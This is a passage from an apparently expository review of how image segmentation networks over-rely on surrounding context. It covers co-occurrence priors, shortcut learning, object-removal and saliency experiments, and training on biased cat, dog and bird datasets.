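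Stuff also had more varied neighbours than things did (3.40 against 3.02), so the surroundings of a surface provide less information, on average, than those of an object. This complicates the idea that models depend on context more when they label surfaces, although a surface's appearance often provides less information as well.

The counts also reflect the choices of photographers and dataset builders. People usually photograph skateboards when someone is riding them, so the share of 90 percent probably overstates how often a real skateboard has a person nearby. Lin and colleagues' search for "dog + car" must have returned more pictures of dogs with cars than a random sample of Flickr would contain, and when they removed posed pictures, they discarded many objects that were alone. ADE20K covers 900 scene types, which gives rarely visited places more weight than they have in most people's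 lives.

Co-occurrence counts also depend on how annotators label images. COCO has no masks for desks, because workers confused them with dining tables, so counts from its masks can't show that keyboards are usually on desks. Counts can also leave out objects that are in the photograph. Zhou and colleagues had their annotator relabel 61 ADE20K images after six months, and objects that appeared in only one of the two versions accounted for 5.9 percent of the pixels. In a comparison with an outside annotator, missing objects accounted for 35.8 percent. Annotators also see the whole image, and one who can't tell from a grey patch whether it is road or sidewalk will probably look for cars too. If so, the "correct" label already depends on context.

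### From counts to labels

Bayes' rule shows how frequencies like these should affect a label. Let *a* be the appearance of a patch of paving and *k* its context, here whether the image contains a car. Then

P(road | a, k) / P(sidewalk | a, k) = [P(a | road, k) / P(a | sidewalk, k)] × [P(road | k) / P(sidewalk | k)]

This is always true, but the first ratio on the right still depends on the context. The earlier example of the boat and the car avoided this by treating appearance and context as independent once the class is fixed. Here, that means a road looks the same whether or not there is a car in the image, and so does a sidewalk. Under this assumption, *k* drops out of the first ratio:

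odds of road against sidewalk = appearance ratio × contextual prior odds

Suppose the patch's appearance favours road by 2 to 1. In images with a car, the prior odds are 4 to 1 for road. In images without one, many of which show parks and squares, they are 3 to 1 for sidewalk. (These numbers are invented.)

| Appearance ratio | With a car (prior 4:1) | Without a car (prior 1:3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 for road | 8:1, labelled road | 2:3, labelled sidewalk |
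| 50:1 for road | 200:1, labelled road | about 17:1, labelled road |

Removing the car changes the ambiguous patch's label from road to sidewalk but leaves the clear patch's label unchanged. The label depends on the car only if the appearance ratio is between 1:4 and 3:1. Outside that range, appearance decides the label. The range widens as the two priors move apart, so the stronger the co-occurrence in the training data, the clearer an object has to be before its label stops depending on its surroundings.

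The independence assumption is only roughly true. Cars cast shadows on the road and hide parts of it, so they change what the visible paving looks like. Neighbouring objects also provide overlapping evidence. If a car, a traffic light and a lane marking each multiply the odds of road by 4, treating them as independent multiplies the odds by 64. But all three mostly indicate the same thing, a busy street, so the right factor might be closer to 6. Unlike a formula that multiplies separate terms, a network that learns all its weights together can correct for this overlap.

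By this rule, relying on context is optimal as long as the frequencies stay the same. In training images without cars, 60 percent of the patches whose appearance favours road by 2 to 1 are sidewalk, so "sidewalk" is the best guess even though it is wrong 40 percent of the time. In a city with many empty streets, the prior odds without a car might be 2 to 1 for road. The odds that such a patch is road are then 4 to 1, and the model, which still guesses "sidewalk", is wrong 80 percent of the time.

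*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026), a paper from a different field, formally defines the extreme case. In training, the spurious feature carries information about the answer that the core feature lacks, and in deployment it carries none. Cars do not quite fit this definition, because their presence still makes a road more likely in the new city. The association is weaker there, so a model should give it less weight rather than ignore it.

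The same reasoning applies to edited images. Erasing a car from a photo of a street does not change whether the paving is road. But a model with the right priors for its training data would still lower the odds of road, because images without cars in that data show parks more often than images with cars do. A changed label on ambiguous paving is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance. If the label changes on paving whose appearance favours road by 50 to 1, the model must be giving the car's absence far more weight than the data support.

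### Why networks may rely on context more than they should

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, turned this comparison with an optimal model into a measurement:

shortcut bias = reliance of the trained model − reliance of the optimal classifier

A model's reliance on a shortcut feature is how closely its decisions follow that feature, minus how closely they follow the core feature. The optimal classifier may also rely on the shortcut to some extent, so only reliance beyond that level counts as bias. Hermann and colleagues explain this excess by distinguishing a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. An optimal classifier would weigh features by predictivity alone.

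They first tested this on artificial data with two features. The core feature matched the class 90 percent of the time and the shortcut 85 percent, but the shortcut's values were 64 times larger in the input. Networks trained on these data relied on the shortcut more than the optimal classifier did, and deeper networks relied on it even more. They then made images of a circle and a square whose colours indicated the class. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied too much on the larger shape, even when its colour predicted the class less reliably. Backgrounds usually take up more of an image than objects do, which may partly explain why networks use them so readily.

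A third experiment used Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. The bird itself indicated the label 99 percent of the time. As Hermann and colleagues made the background more predictive in training, the network's accuracy on birds with the wrong background fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. Accuracy on these birds improved when the researchers shrank the background or removed its colour, which supports the idea that the background's availability caused the extra loss of accuracy.

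All of these networks were classifiers. A segmentation model might be less biased, because it has to locate the bird. But it also has to label the water, so it must learn features that detect water, which it could also use to name the bird. We can't tell from the experiments which effect is stronger.

Shah and colleagues showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) that simplicity bias can keep a network from learning harder features at all. In one of their tests, each image combined a handwritten digit with a small photograph. One class had a zero and a car, and the other had a one and a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that the trained networks used only the digit, and that replacing the photograph did not change their output. Larger networks and several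 changes to the training did not help. The 2026 paper also reports a way to find networks that do use the photograph. Networks can evidently represent the harder feature, but ordinary training leads to solutions that don't use it.

The cross-entropy loss helps explain this choice. During training, each example pushes on the scores in proportion to one minus the probability the network gives the correct class. Suppose 95 of 100 pictures of cats and dogs show the animal in its usual scene. At the start, the network gives the correct animal a probability of 0.5 in every picture, so each picture pushes with a strength of 0.5. Once the network has learned to use the scene, it might give the correct animal a probability of 0.95 in the 95 usual pictures, which reduces the push from each to 0.05. Those pictures then provide a tenth of their original pressure to learn what a cat looks like.

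The five unusual pictures still push at 0.95 each, for a total of 4.75, equal to that of the 95 usual pictures. If the probability of the correct label rises to 0.99 for the usual pictures and falls to 0.01 for the unusual ones, the totals become 0.95 and 4.95. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that this can sometimes make a capable model learn the harder feature, because the rare counterexamples eventually outweigh the shortcut.

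But a network can also fit five exceptions by memorising them. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*, trained a linear model on data in which one feature determined the label perfectly and a shortcut agreed with it 90 percent of the time. They tested it on data in which the shortcut agreed only 10 percent of the time. After 50,000 passes through the training data, the model was still no better than chance on the test. It had classified most training examples by the shortcut and memorised the rest. Puli and colleagues attribute this to a tendency of standard training to separate the classes by the widest possible margin. A model can widen that margin by using the shortcut as well as the perfect feature.

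Hermann and colleagues, by contrast, found linear models relatively unbiased. The two studies used different data and measures, and the opportunity to memorise exceptions may explain the disagreement. Either way, a network may not use a feature even if it is perfectly reliable in the training data.

There is also some evidence that the bias follows the counts. *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition* (2025) analyses CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. It derives that object–scene pairs that frequently occur together have a larger effect on CLIP's training. In a test on COCO images, the gap in CLIP's accuracy between women and men correlated with how strongly each was associated with the context, measured by pointwise mutual information. CLIP is trained differently from a segmentation model, so this supports using such scores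 to choose test cases but doesn't show how large the effect would be in segmentation.

### Six predictions

The Bayes calculation and the research on shortcuts lead to six predictions about segmentation models. A model that used context perfectly would also show several of the predicted effects, so the size of each effect matters as well as its direction.

1. **Errors will gather where appearance is ambiguous.** Context can change a label only when the appearance ratio is within a certain range, so small, blurred, partly hidden or featureless regions should suffer most. There is already some support from the cases in which context helps. *Efficient Semantic Understanding from Digital Foveation* (2026) combined sharp views of small regions with a coarse view of the whole ADE20K scene, and found that the coarse view improved recognition of ambiguous objects such as plates and ashcans. If models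 also mislabel large, clear objects in unusual surroundings, they are over-relying on context.

2. **Removing an object's usual company will cause misses or swaps.** In the invented dataset, the odds of a skateboard are 19 to 431 with a person and 1 to 549 without. If we treat these as the prior for a patch whose appearance favours skateboard by 100 to 1, the combined odds are about 4 to 1 for skateboard with the person and 5 to 1 against without. Removing the skateboard changes the odds of a person by the same factor, about 24, but people are common enough that a patch favouring person by 100 to 1 would still be a person by 79 to 1. Rare, inconspicuous objects with common, conspicuous companions should therefore be the most vulnerable. Shetty and colleagues give a similar explanation for why classifiers overuse context for the computer mouse and the skateboard.

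3. **The usual company alone will cause false detections.** Suppose a bread bin looks like a toaster by 3 to 1. In the invented dataset, the prior odds of a toaster are even when there is a microwave, so the bread bin next to one becomes a toaster by 3 to 1. Without a microwave, the odds are about 64 to 1 against. A person should rarely have this effect for skateboards, since only 4 percent of the images with people have one. A model that often reported skateboards near people who had none would be giving the person more weight than the counts justify.

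4. **A stronger correlation in training will widen the gap between usual and unusual cases.** Take a dataset with equal numbers of cats and dogs, and a dog on a sofa whose appearance favours dog by 10 to 1. If 75 percent of the animals are in their usual scene, the prior odds indoors are 3 to 1 for cat and the label remains dog. At 95 percent, they are 19 to 1 and the label becomes cat. The proposal in *When Data Imbalance Helps* suggests that the gap may not always grow steadily, because a shortcut that fits nearly every image may leave the few exceptions with most of the influence on training.

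5. **Ordinary test scores will hide the problem.** On ordinary test images, the priors that cause errors elsewhere raise the score. By Achara and colleagues' figures, a model could outline every animal and name it only from the scene, and still name about 94 percent of the animals correctly in images with a clear setting.

6. **More data of the same kind will not cure it.** A larger sample of the same streets gives a more precise estimate of the prior odds but does not change them. *COCO-Stuff* reports that a model's mIoU rose from 15.9 to 33.2 percent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 118,000 images, but that score comes from ordinary images and could have risen without any change in how the model used context.

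More data could still reduce the excess reliance that comes from simplicity bias. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to find the shortest description of the training labels, counting both the rule and the information needed to correct its mistakes. A simple shortcut is short to state but leaves exceptions, and correcting them takes more information as the data grows. With enough data, a more complex rule with fewer exceptions gives a shorter description. Kasetty and colleagues found that networks switched features in the predicted order on a partly synthetic benchmark. Under their theory, more data can also have the opposite effect, leading a network to learn complex but unreliable cues from the surroundings.

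The rarer the exceptions to a simple rule, the more images it takes before a longer but more accurate rule gives the shorter overall description. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule for recognising animals by their bodies is always right but takes 5,000 more bits to describe than a rule for naming them by the scene. If 5 percent of the images are exceptions to the scene rule, correcting its errors takes about 0.29 bits per image, so the body rule gives the shorter description after about 17,500 images. This rises to about 440,000 images if only one image in 1,000 is an exception, and falls to 5,000 if half of them are.

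## Experiments that remove objects from images

Researchers can test some of these predictions by erasing a car from a photograph of a street and running the model again. Because the model and the visible road stay the same, any change in the road's label must come from the edit. Shetty and colleagues seem to have run the first large test of this kind for semantic segmentation, and their results are still the most direct evidence that such models depend on the objects around a region.

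### Erasing an object and comparing the labels

They tested UPerNet, a convolutional segmentation network, with a 50-layer ResNet at its base. After training on ADE20K, it had an mIoU of 0.377. The test has four steps:

1. Take the annotators' mask for an object, such as a car, and widen it slightly so that it covers the edges.
2. Blank out the pixels under the mask and let a second network fill the hole with plausible background (*inpainting*).
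3. Run the segmentation model on the original and the edited photograph.
4. Compute the IoU of each remaining class in both and compare.

The inpainting network had no access to the segmentation model, so it could not learn to fool it. It works poorly on large holes, so the researchers erased only objects that cover less than 30 percent of the image, and never surfaces such as road or sky. This left 90 classes to erase and 140 whose labels could change. For each pair of classes, they calculated an affected rate:

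AR(cᵢ, cⱼ) = (images where |ΔIoU(cᵢ)| ≥ α after erasing cⱼ) / (images that contain both cᵢ and cⱼ)

Here ΔIoU(cᵢ) is the change in the IoU of class cᵢ, and α is the smallest change that counts. Take four invented photographs with a car and a road, and set α to 0.10:

| Photograph | Road IoU with car | Road IoU after erasing car | Counts as affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | No |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Yes |
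| 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | No |

The affected rate is 50 percent, although one of the two changes is an improvement and the average IoU falls by only 0.03. The paper doesn't give the value of α, so we can't tell how large a change must be to count toward its percentages.

### Which labels changed

Erasing a car affected the road in 21 percent of images and the sidewalk in 22 percent. Erasing a plant affected the pot in 50 percent, which Shetty and colleagues considered harmless. Pillows were affected in 53 percent of images when the object with the most influence on them was erased. Most pairs of classes had rates near zero.

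The researchers then measured how removing cars affected the segmentation of sidewalks in four other networks, whose mIoU ranged from 0.324 to 0.420. The rates were 18 to 22 percent, and the most accurate network had the highest. If the rates come from roughly the 258 validation images with cars, each has a margin of error of about 5 points, so the differences between networks could be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that networks with better benchmark scores depend less on cars.

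The affected rate counts changes in either direction, so the researchers also calculated the average change for each pair. Most changes were for the worse, but erasing a lamp improved the labels of ceiling lights, and erasing an armchair improved those of chairs and sofas. The objects in each group look alike, so the model had probably been confusing them. A high affected rate can therefore occur because the model confuses two classes, not only because it uses one as context for the other.

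The rate also doesn't measure how clear the affected region was. By the Bayes calculation, a model with the right priors should sometimes relabel ambiguous paving when a car disappears, so the 21 percent could include many reasonable changes. The changes in some individual images are harder to justify. In one, erasing a street sign severely changed the labels of the road and sidewalk, although a sign should be weak evidence about distant paving. The researchers remark that removing a small object can drastically affect a far-away region. They chose these images as illustrations, though, and don't report how common such cases are.

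As Achara and colleagues point out, the test also does not separate regions with the wrong name from regions with the wrong outline.

### Whether the inpainting caused the changes

Editing a car out of a photograph also changes the image in other ways. The filled area may be blurred or oddly textured, and the car's shadow may remain on the road if the mask doesn't cover it. If a network has a wide receptive field, the edit can affect its output many pixels away.

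Shetty and colleagues argue that traces of editing would disturb the labels after every removal, whereas only certain pairs of classes showed an effect. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because a model reacting to those traces could produce the same pattern. The hole left by a car usually borders road and often sidewalk, so a smear there could disturb the labels for those two classes without affecting the ceiling in another photograph.

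As a more direct check, they also mirrored the car's mask from left to right and inpainted that region instead, leaving the car in place. The edit had the same size and shape, but the labels hardly changed. They show this for one car and one sign and give no rates. A fuller control would inpaint car-sized patches of empty road in every test image and report how often the labels change.

Better inpainting would help, but newer systems also have faults. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal*, report that current diffusion models can put unrelated content in the hole or fill it with an object shaped like the mask. *Paint by Inpaint* (2024), which uses inpainting to make training data for image editing, reports leftover traces and newly generated objects. These faults could bias a removal test in either direction. A car-shaped remnant still suggests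 a car, so the test would understate the model's dependence on the car, while an unnatural smear could make the test overstate it.

### Photographs that never had a car

Shetty and colleagues also compared unedited ADE20K validation images with and without cars, which avoids the problem of editing traces. Road IoU was 0.86 in the 258 images with cars and 0.68 in the 149 without. Sidewalk IoU was 0.67 with cars and 0.40 without.

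These gaps are large, but the two groups of images differ in other ways. Photographs without cars probably include more parks, courtyards and footpaths, where paving is harder to classify and annotators may be less consistent. Even a model that correctly used cars as context would do somewhat worse without them.

A model's IoU can differ between images with and without cars even if its error rates are the same. Suppose it always labels 10 percent of road pixels as sidewalk and 10 percent of sidewalk pixels as road. In an image with 60 road pixels and 20 sidewalk pixels, the sidewalk's IoU is 18/26, or 0.69. With 60 road pixels and only 5 sidewalk pixels, it is 4.5/11, or 0.41, because the road pixels mislabelled as sidewalk now outnumber the real sidewalk pixels. The paper doesn't report whether sidewalks are smaller in the images without cars, and smaller sidewalks wouldn't explain the fall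 for roads.

The results from the edited and unedited images support each other because the two kinds of image have different weaknesses. Erasing a car may leave traces in the image, though the rest of the scene stays the same. The natural photographs avoid this problem but show different scenes. Dependence on cars would explain both results, and I know of no single alternative that explains them equally well.

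Shetty and colleagues also tried to create the problem deliberately. They cut the task down to three classes (car, road and sidewalk) and separated the images with at least two of these from the images with only one. They then trained one network on all the images and another only on those where the classes co-occur. They repeated this with a training method that adds edited images, which gave the following mIoU scores:

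| Training images | Tested on co-occurring classes | Tested on lone classes |
|---|---|---|
| All (about 5,000) | 0.797 | 0.670 |
| Co-occurring only (about 3,300) | 0.713 | 0.520 |
| All, plus edited images | 0.754 | 0.675 |
| Co-occurring only, plus edited images | 0.86 | 0.646 |

Without edited images, training only on co-occurring classes lowered the score on lone classes by 0.15. The researchers attribute this to overfitting to context. But the network trained only on co-occurring classes had a third less training data, and its score fell by 0.084 even on those classes. The smaller training set could account for that much of the drop, so only the remaining 0.066 clearly needs another explanation. In the last two rows, removing a third of the photographs raised the score on co-occurring classes from 0.754 to 0.86. Scores that change this much for no obvious reason need repeated runs,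 but the paper reports only one score for each condition.

### Setting the object against its context in classifiers

The same researchers gave an image classifier a stricter test. For a photograph with a keyboard and a monitor, they made one copy without the keyboard and another without the monitor. A classifier that relies mainly on the object should give "keyboard" a higher score in the copy that still has the keyboard. In one example, the "keyboard" score was 4.67 in the copy without the keyboard and 1.99 in the copy without the monitor.

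They ran this test on all 80 COCO classes with a network based on VGG-19. In 34 percent of cases, the copy without an object scored higher for that object than the lowest-scoring copy that still contained it. This measure is stricter for photographs with more objects, because each one adds another chance of a low score. When they used the average score instead of the lowest, the share fell to 24 percent.

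The model failed the stricter comparison for the computer mouse in more than 90 percent of cases, although its average precision for the mouse on ordinary images was 0.88. It also had high precision but frequent failures for keyboards, sinks and tennis rackets. For zebras, elephants and giraffes, which look distinctive, it had high precision and few failures. These results fit the prediction that inconspicuous objects that appear alongside more noticeable ones are the most vulnerable.

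A wrong order means that the context affected the classifier's score more than the object did. This nearly meets the definition of over-reliance, but the object may have been unclear. In the classifier's 256×256-pixel images, a mouse can be a smudge, and a monitor may then be better evidence that a mouse is present. A rate of wrong orders above 90 percent is still hard to explain by unclear objects alone. The segmentation test doesn't allow this comparison because it erases the context but never the object being labelled.

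### Training on edited images

To address this, Shetty and colleagues trained the segmentation model on photographs with objects erased as well as on the originals. The correct label for the road stays the same when a car is erased, so a model that relies on the car to recognize the road makes errors during training.

Erasing randomly chosen objects lowered mIoU on ADE20K from 0.377 to 0.320. The paper attributes the drop to large objects, such as beds and sofas, which the inpainting network replaced badly. Favouring small objects instead gave 0.379. The best version favoured classes that the model already labelled well, so that harder ones remained, and also penalised the model for predicting the erased class in the inpainted area.

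| Measure | Original model | Best version with edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Road affected by erasing a car | 21% | 9% |
| Sidewalk affected by erasing a car | 22% | 14% |
| Road IoU in photographs without cars | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Sidewalk IoU in photographs without cars | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Sidewalk IoU in photographs with cars | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| mIoU on ADE20K | 0.377 | 0.385 |
| mIoU on PASCAL-Context | 0.284 | 0.293 |

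The affected rates may overstate how well the remedy works, because the same inpainting method produced the training and test images and the model could have learned to ignore its traces. The unedited photographs are a fairer test. Sidewalk IoU rose by 0.06 in photographs without cars and fell slightly in those with cars. The model therefore did not simply get better at segmenting sidewalks in general, and part of its difficulty in scenes without cars was avoidable. But the gap between the two groups shrank only from 0.27 to 0.19, and the remaining gap may come from the scenes themselves or from a dependence on cars that the training did not remove.

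The classifier results also suggest caution about using removal tests as a target, because the version of the training that improved more on the edited test improved less on real photographs of unusual scenes. One version only added edited images, and the other also penalised the classifier for scoring the copies in the wrong order. The penalty cut the stricter failure rate from 34 to 25 percent, while adding images alone cut it to 32 percent. On UnRel, a collection of real photographs of objects in unusual relationships, adding images alone raised mean average precision from 0.50 to 0.54, while the version with the penalty reached 0.52.

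A comparable test for segmentation would need masks for such photographs. *Feature Binding with Category-Dependant MixUp for Semantic Segmentation and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) notes that neither UnRel nor the similar Out-of-Context collection has them.

### Finding the context that a prediction needs

Erasing objects one by one tests only the objects that someone thought to erase. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, work in the opposite direction. They keep the object, replace everything around it with a constant colour, and search for the smallest part of the surroundings that brings the original prediction back. The search adjusts a coarse map M, with values from 0 (context hidden) to 1 (context visible), to minimise

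λ‖M‖₁ + ‖R ∘ max(f(x) − f(x_M), 0)‖₁ / ‖R‖₁

where R marks the object's pixels, f(x) is the network's score for the class in the original image, and f(x_M) is its score when only the context in M is visible. The first term grows with the amount of visible context. The second is the average loss of score inside the object, and it ignores any gain. The constant λ sets how much a small map is worth compared with a full recovery of the score. If the object alone is enough, the best map is empty.

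To check the method, Hoyer and colleagues made a dataset with a known bias. Each image shows a handwritten digit filled with one texture, on a background whose upper and lower halves have two other textures. In the biased versions, one digit always appears with a particular background texture, in either half. That texture never appears with other digits in the strong version, but sometimes does in the weak version. A network trained on either version labelled the biased digit less accurately when the textures were random, so it had learned to use the background texture as a shortcut.

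The maps revealed the bias without the use of unbiased images. They showed more context for the biased digit than for the others, and over 90 percent of that context lay in the half with the telltale texture. Three older methods, which measure how sensitive the score is to small changes in each pixel, placed only about half of the context there, no better than chance.

Biasing the digit nine also made the network worse at recognizing fours on the unbiased test, probably because a four on the "nine" texture looked like a nine. The maps did not show this effect because grid saliency finds only context that supports a prediction and cannot show context that counts against the correct one.

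Hoyer and colleagues then applied the method to the network DeepLabv3+ on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. When the network labelled a rider correctly, bicycles made up 22 percent of the important context. When it mistook a rider for an ordinary person, bicycles made up 10 percent and buildings 24 percent. Bicycles made up 18 percent for people it mistook for riders, but only 3 percent for people it labelled correctly. The network evidently uses bicycles to identify riders, but the cue is hardly spurious, because a bicycle is part of what makes someone a rider.

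These averages also exclude cases in which the map was empty or the search recovered less than about 90 percent of the original score. They describe which context the network uses when it needs context, but not how often that happens. Some groups are very small, such as the eight images in which the network mistook a car for a motorcycle.

One COCO photograph comes closer to showing over-reliance on context. The network labelled a cow on a road as a horse, and grid saliency marked the road as the context responsible. With the surroundings hidden, the network labelled the animal a cow, so the animal's own pixels were enough for the right label and the context led the network to the wrong one.

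The method shows only that some piece of context is sufficient to restore a score. Another piece might work equally well, and the researchers found that they could often shrink their maps further without much loss. Erasing an object instead tests whether the prediction still holds without that object when everything else is present. A constant background is also more unusual than an inpainted street, so a network may fail on it for reasons unrelated to missing context.

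### Tracing context through the network

*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) takes a third approach, examining the network's internal channels. It treats each channel as a concept, such as a spotted skin or a vertical bar. The method starts from the score of a predicted object and divides it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each unit contributed. If a unit has a share of 10 and its two inputs contributed 70 and 30 percent of its value, the inputs receive shares of 7 and 3. Following only the part of the score that passes through one channel shows which pixels made that concept contribute to the prediction.

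A concept's *context score* is the share of this positive relevance that falls outside the object. The score depends on the class, since one channel responded to waves around boats but also to feathers on birds and blankets on beds. Dreyer and colleagues checked the scores by disturbing the backgrounds and measuring how much each concept's relevance changed. The scores' correlation with these changes was 0.55 and 0.68 for two segmentation networks, and 0.80 and 0.71 for two object detectors. For segmentation, the context score is therefore only a rough guide to how much a concept's relevance changes when the background does.

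Their best evidence comes from object detection. Frisbee detections relied on channels that respond to dogs, and in one photograph the detector missed the frisbee after the researchers removed the dog by inpainting. The average effect was modest by comparison. Switching off the dog channels lowered the frisbee score by about 6 percent in images with a dog and had no significant effect in images without one.

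In the training data, 97 percent of surfboards appear with a person, but only 5 percent of people appear with a surfboard. Switching off person channels reduced surfboard scores more than switching off surfboard channels reduced person scores, as expected from the co-occurrence counts. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on a segmentation model.

Such maps can help researchers find objects they might not have thought to erase, such as the dog. The maps alone can't establish over-reliance, because relevance outside the object may be legitimate context. Maps taken from deep layers can also give misleading locations. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) took pairs of images, one with a cue and one without, and replaced a classifier's internal values at the cue's location with those from the image without it. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers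 but not in later ones, because by then the information had spread to other positions. Dreyer and colleagues partly avoid this problem by tracing relevance back to the pixels.

### Later tests with edited images

Shetty and colleagues published the conference version of their study in June 2019 and tested only convolutional networks. Repeats of the affected-rate measurement on newer segmentation models are hard to find, but removal tests spread to other tasks. Shetty's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial content manipulation for analyzing and improving model robustness* (2021), extended the wider work on image editing to object detection and visual question answering. *CFCamo* (2026), a paper on camouflaged objects, lists the BEAF benchmark, which compares vision-language models' answers before and after a removal.

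The closest later test on segmentation replaces objects instead of erasing them. For *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning*, Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025) made 3,673 pairs of photographs in which one object is replaced with a similar one, such as a blue bus with a yellow taxi, while the surroundings stay the same. They tested vision-language models that outline the object named in a written request. A model asked to outline a bus in the edited photograph should outline nothing.

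Li and colleagues' *confusion mask score* is 0 if the model outlines nothing and 1 if it outlines the wrong object exactly. LISA-7B averaged 0.31 when they requested the substitute object (such as a taxi) in the original photograph, and 0.73 when they requested the original object (such as a bus) in the edited one. Seven of the eight existing models they tested scored higher in the second case. Resemblance between a bus and a taxi should cause mistakes in both cases, so the difference may well come from surroundings that suit the original object better. But traces of the bus left in the edited photograph could have the same effect. Another of their measures, based on changes in IoU, gives the opposite result for three of the eight models.

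Many segmentation systems now use transformers, for which there is some evidence about how context affects internal representations but less about how it affects the predicted labels. Kumar and Jain (2026), in *Object Context Leaves a Halo*, studied DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns general features from unlabelled images. They fed it the same patch of background as part of a whole photograph and as part of a crop, and measured how much the patch's internal representation changed. In versions with *registers*, extra tokens that can store information about the whole image, patches within about 16 pixels of an object changed 8 to 20 percent more than distant patches at the same position in the frame. In versions without registers, this difference disappeared once they controlled for position.

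The effect was strongest in the middle layers and mostly faded towards the output, so it might not change the labels that a segmentation model derives from the final features. Cropping also removes much more than one object, and patches near an object can contain a few of its pixels. Kumar and Jain say the experiments that would distinguish between these explanations are removing the object and replacing the background.

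## Training experiments that vary the correlation or the labels

Editing a photograph can show what a trained model depends on, but not whether the training data caused the dependence. Testing that requires training the same network on datasets that differ in one respect and comparing the results. Shetty and colleagues attempted this in their three-class trial, but one training set was a third smaller than the other. Achara and colleagues kept the sizes almost equal and changed only how often an animal and its background match.

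### Changing how often animal and background agree

One of their datasets adds pixel labels to Waterbirds, the composite images of land and water birds. The other uses unedited COCO photographs of a cat or a dog, indoors or outdoors. For every pixel, the model chooses between background and the two animals. In the balanced training sets, all four combinations of animal and setting are equally common, so the setting gives no information about the animal. In the biased sets, 95 percent of the animals are in their usual setting (land birds on land, water birds on water, cats indoors, dogs outdoors). There are two usual and two unusual combinations, with these numbers of images:

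| Dataset | Each usual combination | Each unusual combination |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, balanced training | 615 | 615 |
| Birds, 95% training | 1,167 | 62 |
| Birds, test | 642 | 642 |
| Cats and dogs, balanced training | 417 | 417 |
| Cats and dogs, 95% training | 792 | 42 |
| Cats and dogs, test | 125 | 125 |

The networks were U-Nets, which compress an image with an encoder and then expand the result to a full-size segmentation. Achara and colleagues tried a convolutional encoder (ResNet-50) and a transformer (MiT-B2). They sorted the true animal pixels in the test images into three groups: *correct*, *flipped* (labelled as the other animal) and *missed* (labelled as background). With ordinary cross-entropy training, the percentages were:

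| Data and encoder | Flipped, balanced | Flipped, 95% | Missed, balanced | Missed, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-50 | 5.7 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| Birds, MiT-B2 | 6.1 | 10.0 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Cats and dogs, ResNet-50 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Cats and dogs, MiT-B2 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 8.3 |

For birds, the biased training mostly affected which kind of bird the network named and had little effect on the outline. The ResNet-50 network still labelled 96 percent of the bird pixels as some kind of bird, but the number it labelled as the wrong kind more than doubled. These figures average over usual and unusual combinations of bird and background. If both have equally many bird pixels, and the network did no worse on the usual ones than it did after balanced training, it labelled about 20 to 25 percent of the bird pixels in the unusual ones as the wrong kind. A model that named birds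 only by their background would have mislabelled all of them.

The evidence is weaker for cats and dogs than for birds. Achara and colleagues tested four training methods with each of two encoders, which gives eight comparisons per dataset. Flips rose in all eight for birds, by 4 to 7 percentage points, but in only six for cats and dogs. With 500 test images and one result per configuration, a rise of less than a percentage point could be chance. The transformer also seldom confused cats with dogs after balanced training, and by the Bayes calculation, the setting is unlikely to change the label when the animal's appearance is clear.

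Mean IoU would show that something had gone wrong in these tests, but not what. Suppose a test set has one cat and one dog, each covering 100 pixels, and a model makes the same error on both:

| Error on each animal | IoU of each class | IoU of the outline, ignoring names |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20 pixels | 80/100 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Includes 25 background pixels | 100/125 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gives 11 pixels the other animal's name | 89/111 = 0.80 | 1.00 |

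All three models have an mIoU of 0.80 over the two animals, although the third outlines both perfectly. Mistaking a pixel of one animal for the other lowers mIoU more than missing it, because the mistake lowers the IoU of both classes.

The bird results support the prediction that a stronger correlation widens the gap between usual and unusual cases, but with only two levels of correlation, they can't show whether the gap grows steadily. The task is also close to a worst case for flips, since it has only two animal classes and they look alike. A 95 percent correlation may be realistic for cats and dogs in COCO, if the natural counts are right, but most pairs of classes are less closely tied to a setting. The test was lenient in one respect, because Achara and colleagues used validation images balanced across the four combinations to decide when to stop training, which favours models that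 handle unusual cases well. A developer with only ordinary images couldn't do this.

### Hiding the animal or the background

Even a model that combined the evidence correctly would make some of these flips. If the setting agrees with the label in 95 percent of images, it favours the matching label by 19 to 1, so the model should mislabel a bird in the other setting whenever the bird's appearance favours the correct label by less than that. To look for a further cause, Achara and colleagues used the true masks to replace either the background or the animal with a uniform average colour.

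When they kept only the background, the networks from biased training flipped far more than those from balanced training, as we would expect if the former had learned to name the animal by its setting. When they kept only the animal, the networks from biased training still flipped somewhat more, especially on birds. If these networks had learned the birds' appearance equally well, they would have made no extra errors once the background was gone. Biased training therefore seems to have made the networks use the setting more and learn less about the birds. The earlier cross-entropy calculation suggests the second effect.

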